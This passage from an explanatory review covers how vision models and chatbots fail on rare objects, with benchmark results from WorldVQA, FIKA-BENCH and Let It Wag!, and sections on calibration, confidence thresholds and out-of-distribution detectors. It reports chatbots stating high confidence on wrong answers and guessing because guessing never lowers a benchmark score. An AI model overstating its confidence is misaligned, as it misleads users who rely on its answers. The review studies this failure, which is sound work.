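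These results support the label-preference view more directly than a correlation could, because the researchers created the imbalance themselves and watched the errors appear. However, the rare classes were rare only in the extra training. The models recognised most of these foods before it, and it lowered accuracy over all 20 classes from 86.4% to 81.9%, so the simplest remedy would have been to skip it. By contrast, a model whose original training included hardly any night snakes may have little suppressed ability to recognise them, and so little to recover.

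### Looking the object up

A system that has trouble naming what a picture shows might do better if it could search an encyclopedia. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, let versions of the chatbot Qwen3-VL search Wikipedia up to 20 times before answering. The task was entity linking, in which the model gets a picture and a passage with one phrase marked, in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese, and has to give the title of the English Wikipedia article on whatever the phrase refers to.

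The best version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.9%, 6.9 points above the best earlier system. The researchers also looked at the rarest 5% of entities by each of 15 measures, such as page views or the number of languages with an article. Among these groups, the largest lead over the earlier system was 23.3 points.

Those leads come from comparing two different models, so they overstate how much searching helped. With the same model, searching added 3.8 points overall and up to 18.8 on a rare group. Long reasoning without a search made no significant difference on the rare groups, because it did not supply the information that the model had not stored or could not access.

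Searching can also overcorrect. A version of the model without long reasoning lost 4.9 points overall when it used a simple keyword search, but gained 8 to 13 points on several rare groups. It could already identify many well-known entities correctly, but the large number of search results led it to wrong answers. The smallest models, with 2 billion parameters, did worse overall with a search than without one.

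Entity linking is easier than naming an object from a photograph, because the marked phrase gives the model something to search for. In one example, the passage mentions a "cruise ship" and the picture shows the words "Diamond Princess" on the hull. A photograph of a night snake has no accompanying phrase or visible name, so the model would have to turn the picture into a query such as "small blotched snake, dark bar behind eye". Min and colleagues' clue-rewarding training tried to improve this step. "Rare" also has a different meaning in entity linking, where many of the rare groups consist of entities with little documentation, whereas the night snake has plenty of text but few pictures.

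*FIKA-BENCH* (Li and Peng, 2026) leaves out the helpful phrase. Its 311 pictures show products, plants, animals, vehicles, landmarks and museum pieces, each with a question that asks for the specific name. Li and Peng kept a picture only if human annotators could find a web page that supported the answer. They also removed pictures whose answer a system could find by tracing the photograph back to its original dataset. Naming only the general category, or a lookalike, counts as wrong.

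No system did well. The highest score was 25.1%, from Kimi-K2.6 without tools. The best score with tools was 19.0%, from Qwen3.5-397B using OpenClaw, a program that lets a model inspect images and search the web. Without tools, the same model scored 18.3%, a difference of two pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, improved from 9.0% to 13.8% with OpenClaw but fell to 8.4% with OpenCode, a similar program.

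The scores are low partly because Li and Peng built much of the collection by discarding pictures that other strong models had already named correctly. The 25% figure therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots recognise objects in general. Not every system had a fair chance to use its tools, either. About 90% of Qwen3-VL-8B's tool calls in OpenClaw ended in an error, and in OpenCode it used a tool on fewer than half the pictures.

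Li and Peng attribute most of the failures with tools to retrieving the wrong object and to poor visual judgement, rather than to broken tools. Pengpun and colleagues found a similar problem even when the system had a phrase to search for. In 72% of their best system's errors, the search never returned the right entity. In one case, the model mistook a Japanese newspaper abbreviation for the United States for a surname and searched for that. A chatbot that mistakes a night snake for a garter snake is likely to look up garter snakes, and the article it finds will describe a snake much like the one in the picture.

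## Whether larger models remove the errors or know when they are guessing

If larger models come to recognise rare objects nearly as well as common ones, errors like the mislabelled night snake will be temporary. If they don't, users need a system that at least flags labels that are likely to be wrong.

More training pictures alone would close the gap slowly, because accuracy on an object rises with the logarithm of the number of pictures that show it. In the tests by Parashar and colleagues, five times as many pictures narrowed the gap from about 13 points to 10. If every further fivefold increase also removed 3 points, closing the gap would take about 400 billion pictures, or 200 times as many as in LAION-2B. This is a crude extrapolation from two models, and developers also enlarge the networks and choose better data. Tests of actual models are therefore more informative.

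### Rare concepts and 40 CLIP models

Udandarao and colleagues built an early test of this kind, Let It Wag!, from the 290 concepts that appeared least often across their training collections, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They downloaded 130,000 pictures, about 450 per concept, and checked the labels by hand, so the test should have fewer of the bad labels that affect ImageNet's night snakes.

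All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on these pictures of rare concepts than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, but the gap seemed to shrink as models improved. On a plot of rare-concept scores against ImageNet scores, the line through the high-capacity models had a slope of 1.58, so a gain of one point on ImageNet came with a gain of 1.58 points on the rare concepts. For example, if a model on a line with that slope scored 60% on ImageNet and 40% on the rare concepts, a model with 70% on ImageNet would score about 56% on the rare concepts, reducing the gap from 20 points to 14.

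Some of that slope would be expected even if rare objects got no special benefit. Suppose a better model's odds of being right are 1.7 times as high as a weaker model's on both tests. Accuracy might then rise from 70% to 80% on ImageNet and from 50% to 63% on the rare concepts. That slope of 1.3 arises only because higher scores have less room to rise.

The models differed in training data as well as size, so the slope doesn't isolate the effect of size. And if the models chose only among the test's own 290 names, as is usual, then, as in BioCLIP's test of rare species, they had no common names to choose by mistake. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models do worse on rare concepts "regardless of their model scale", which is compatible with the slope because the gap could shrink in larger models without disappearing.

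### WorldVQA, a test of naming for chatbots

The recognition results on Let It Wag! date from 2024 and cover only CLIP models. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, January 2026), from researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tests recent chatbots. It contains 3,500 pictures, each with a question that asks for a name, such as "What bird is in the picture?" (a chestnut shortwing). The subjects include plants, landmarks, vehicles, logos and video-game characters. The researchers excluded questions that require reading text in the picture, doing arithmetic or recalling a second fact. They also discarded near-copies of pictures in LAION and another large web collection, and replaced some of them with stills from videos.

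An answer has to be as specific as the question demands, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. Gemini 3 Pro named 47.4% of the subjects correctly, Kimi K2.5 46.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 36.8% and GPT-5.2 28.0%. These scores leave out pictures of people, because several models refused to identify them. GPT-5.2's score may be a little low. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.5* reports that about 10% of GPT-5.2's attempts in a group of vision tests that included WorldVQA produced no output and counted as wrong.

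Both leading models helped build the test. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, used Kimi and GPT to suggest some of the subjects, and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether each picture was clear enough to support its answer. If pictures that were hard for Gemini to interpret were more likely to fail this check, the test would slightly favour Gemini.

Size helped, but it explains only a small part of the differences. Qwen3-VL scored 17.7% with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 23.5% with 235 billion. Kimi K2.5 is about four times as large as the bigger Qwen model and scored twice as high. At the rate of improvement seen between the two Qwen models, the extra size would add only about 4 points. Most of Kimi K2.5's lead must come from something else, probably its training data.

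Zhou and colleagues checked whether the harder pictures showed rarer things by looking up each name's frequency rank in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, the collection built from 500,000 search phrases. Names that most models got right were concentrated among the most frequent phrases. Names that few or no models got right tended to be rarer, although brands and people were relatively frequent at every level of difficulty.

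Zhou and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from scarce knowledge rather than unclear pictures. Scarce knowledge is a plausible cause, but the ranking can't rule out resemblance to other objects. The chestnut shortwing has a rarer name than "Swan Lake", but it is also a small brown bird with many lookalikes. The analysis also doesn't show whether the wrong names were more common than the right ones.

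The researchers do report one kind of common answer, a general term such as "flower" instead of a species, which the models frequently gave to questions about nature and culture. One published question asks for the name of a flower, a freesia, so answering "flower" would just repeat the question. In other cases, a general term may be the most a model can say reliably. The grading counts any answer that is too general as wrong, just like the name of the wrong species, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

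### Why 47% is not an estimate of everyday accuracy

To filter out easy pictures, Zhou and colleagues gave every candidate picture to five leading models. They dropped the pictures that all five named correctly and some of those that three or four named correctly. In the final test, three or four models got about 31% of the pictures right, one or two got another 41% right, and none got the remaining 28% right.

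An invented example shows how much this can lower a score:

| Screening models that were right | Candidate pictures | Kept in the test | A new model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| Most | 200 | 100 | 95% |
| One or two | 120 | 120 | 40% |
| None | 80 | 80 | 0% |

The new model correctly names 838 of the 1,000 candidates (84%) and 143 of the 300 pictures in the test (48%). The test result is about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's real score. To do this calculation for the real test, outsiders would need to know how many pictures Moonshot dropped, but everyday accuracy is surely higher than the published scores.

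The screening also makes later models look better by comparison. The hardest group consists of pictures that the five screening models got wrong. A sixth model that is just as good overall but makes different mistakes will get some of those right, and its score will drop less when pictures that were easy for all five are removed. So a somewhat higher score for a newer model doesn't prove that it recognises more things than the original five.

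### Later scores under different rules

ByteDance, another Chinese company, has published WorldVQA scores for two generations of models. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* reports scores for the earlier generation. They are within 2 points of Moonshot's for all three models that both companies tested, so the companies probably used similar procedures. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* doesn't describe the testing procedure for the next generation, but it marks results obtained with tools on several other tests and none on WorldVQA, so the two generations' scores seem comparable.

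| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Seed2.0 Pro | 49.9% | Seed2.1 Pro | 53.0% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.6% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 26.3% | GPT-5.5 | 34.6% |

Newer models are evidently not always better at naming things. Two of the four scored lower than their predecessors, though Claude's drop is too small to mean much.

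ByteDance's gains may come from better-chosen data, since *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) lists long-tail knowledge among the problems the series was meant to address. Size doesn't explain the scores within the series either, since Seed2.0 Mini, apparently the smallest version, scored higher (47.6%) than Seed2.0 Lite (44.0%).

Kimi K3 allows a more direct comparison of sizes, but under different rules. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*. On Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, Moonshot reports a score of 51.0% on "WorldVQA ForceAnswer". The page doesn't explain this variant, but the name suggests that models had to answer every question.

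Kimi K2.5 left 2.1% of the questions unanswered. If it had answered them all correctly, its score would have been 48.4%. So K3 gained between 2.6 and 4.7 points from nearly three times as many parameters, assuming nothing else in the procedure changed. Almost all the added parameters were outside the image encoder, which has about 400 million in both models, so they couldn't supply visual details that the encoder missed.

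On the same variant, Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%, about 4 points more than in ByteDance's test. That difference is almost as large as K3's gain over K2.5, so comparisons across the two sets of rules are unreliable.

StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports an even higher score, 58.1%, but this model had a visual search tool. StepFun says it added the tool to make up for knowledge the model lacks because of its limited size. In the same comparison, Kimi K2.6 scored 56.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.6%, apparently also with search. GPT-5.5's score is 16 to 20 points higher than in the other two companies' tests, a much larger difference than the 8 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2.

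Search may help this much because most of WorldVQA's pictures come from the web. A tool that searches by image might find the original page and a caption naming the object. Li and Peng guarded against a similar shortcut in FIKA-BENCH, where tools barely helped the larger models. A hiker's new photograph of a night snake has no original page. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), an online leaderboard, nevertheless ranks Step 3.7 Flash, Seed2.1 Pro and Kimi K3 in a single list.

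None of these developers' pages gives separate scores for common and rare subjects, so the pages don't show whether the gap between the two is closing. Kimi K3's extra points could all have come from famous landmarks. Developers could show whether the gap is closing by publishing accuracy for each range of name frequency, using the ranks Moonshot has already looked up.

### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

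A model that can't name a rare object could still warn the user by giving a low confidence. To test this, Zhou and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a confidence between 0 and 100%. They then sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the total number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and the last part is the difference between accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a chatbot names 100 snakes. It states 95% confidence on 80 of them and gets 40 right, for an accuracy of 50% and a difference of 45 points. On the other 20 it states 60% confidence and gets 8 right, for an accuracy of 40% and a difference of 20 points. The calibration error is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20, or 40 points, compared with 0 for a perfectly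 calibrated model.

The best result on WorldVQA was almost as bad. Kimi K2.5 had a calibration error of 37.9%, GPT-5.1 42.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 44.0% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL 69.0%. Gemini's stated confidence was at least 95% in over 85% of cases. If its accuracy was about 47%, as in the main test, at least 44% of those confident answers were wrong, even if they included every answer it got right.

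A low calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence drops when it is guessing. If two models state 95% confidence in every answer, and one is right half the time and the other a quarter of the time, their calibration errors are 45 and 70 points, although neither ever reports lower confidence. Larger models could therefore improve on this measure just by naming more things correctly. GPT-5.1 was the only model that expressed low confidence to any extent, but its calibration error was worse than Kimi K2.5's, partly because it got far fewer names right.

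Zhou and colleagues also report a slope, which measures how closely accuracy rises with stated confidence and is ideally 1. The slope is more useful for deciding which answers to trust. It was 0.550 for Kimi K2.5, 0.541 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.396 for GPT-5.1 and 0.252 for Qwen3-VL, so accuracy did rise with stated confidence, but by much less than it should have.

Removing the easy pictures exaggerates the overconfidence too. If the new model in the invented table reports 95% confidence on every picture, its calibration error is 11 points on all 1,000 candidates and 47 points on the 300 in the test. Marking general terms wrong may exaggerate it a little more, because a model that is rightly 99% confident in the answer "flower" is recorded as making a confident mistake. Even so, a model that could detect its likely mistakes would have been much less confident on pictures this hard.

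Models can also decline to answer, but most rarely did. Gemini 3 Pro left 0.6% of the questions unanswered and Qwen3-VL none. GPT-5.1 left 16.3%, by far the most, but was right on only 29.3% of the questions it answered. Its accuracy over all questions was 24.5%, so even if every answer it withheld would have been wrong, declining raised its accuracy on answered questions by less than 5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 declined a third as often and was just as accurate when it answered.

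A refusal and a wrong name both earn nothing on the main score, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training which favours assertive answers is partly responsible for the overconfidence. A variant of the test forces models to answer, so Kimi K3's score doesn't show whether it would say it was unsure.

### Why a confidence threshold can miss a night snake

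A system can be set to show a label only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. This safeguard works poorly when the confidence comes from a learned preference for common labels.

In the earlier example, 10,000 pictures of garter snakes and 500 of night snakes look alike, and the system gives "garter snake" a probability of 95% on all of them. Since 95% of them are garter snakes, its calibration error is zero. Yet it mislabels all 500 night snakes with 95% confidence, and withholding answers below 90% confidence would catch none of these mistakes. Raising the threshold to 96% would catch them all, but the system would also withhold 10,000 correct answers, or 20 for each mistake it prevented.

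Label shift makes the confidence misleading. For the herpetologist who photographs the two species equally often, answers given with 95% confidence on such pictures would be right only about 2% of the time. A single photograph can't show that the mix of species has changed.

A threshold catches some night snakes, but mainly those the system nearly recognised. With 1,000 garter snakes in training for every night snake, the confidence in both names is below 90% only if the picture fits "night snake" between about 111 and 9,000 times better than "garter snake". A photograph that clearly shows the bar behind the eye may be in that range. If a leaf covers the bar, the evidence for "night snake" is weaker and the system becomes more confident in the wrong name.

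A system that is unsure of the species can still name a broader category. If it gives "garter snake" 62% and "night snake" 38%, neither name passes the threshold, but the two add up to 100% for "snake". That answer may be more useful to a hiker than a guess at the species, although WorldVQA would mark it wrong. This fallback also requires the uncertainty to show in the probabilities, so it doesn't help when the system labels a night snake a garter snake with 95% confidence.

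### Detectors that flag rare objects as unknown

Researchers have also built out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to reject pictures of things absent from the training data. Some reject a picture if the highest probability among the known labels is low. Others reject it if its representation is far from those of all the training pictures. Both methods also tend to reject pictures of rare classes that the system was trained on.

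In 2022, Haotao Wang and colleagues found that existing detectors of unknown objects did considerably worse when the training data had a long tail of rare classes. They argued that the networks had trouble telling pictures of rare known classes from pictures of unknown things.

The training pictures of a rare class include few views, so a new photograph of a night snake may be far from all of them, and a detector that measures distance then rejects it as unknown. The same detector may accept a species that was never in the training data because it looks like a garter snake and is therefore close to the garter snake pictures.

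The overall false-alarm rate can hide this, much as overall accuracy hides failures on rare classes. Suppose a detector receives 900 pictures of common species, 50 of rare known species and 50 of unknown species. It rejects 45 of the common ones, 30 of the rare ones and 35 of the unknown ones. Its false-alarm rate is 75 out of 950, or about 8%, over all known species. For the rare ones alone it is 60%, nearly as high as the 70% of unknown-species pictures that it correctly rejects.

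Wang and colleagues addressed this by adding pictures of unrelated things to the training data and teaching the network to keep its representations of rare classes away from them. The choice of added pictures probably matters a great deal, because teapots and buses would do little to teach a network the difference between a rare snake it should know and a snake it has never been shown.

The system can therefore fail on a rare object in two ways. If the picture closely resembles a common class, the system may confidently label it as that class, and the detector will accept it. If the picture resembles nothing in the training data, the detector may reject it even though the system was trained on that class. Rejection is often less harmful, depending on what happens to the rejected pictures. A camera-trap project that deletes them will lose records of its rarest animals first, while one that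 sends them to an expert will get many of those animals identified.
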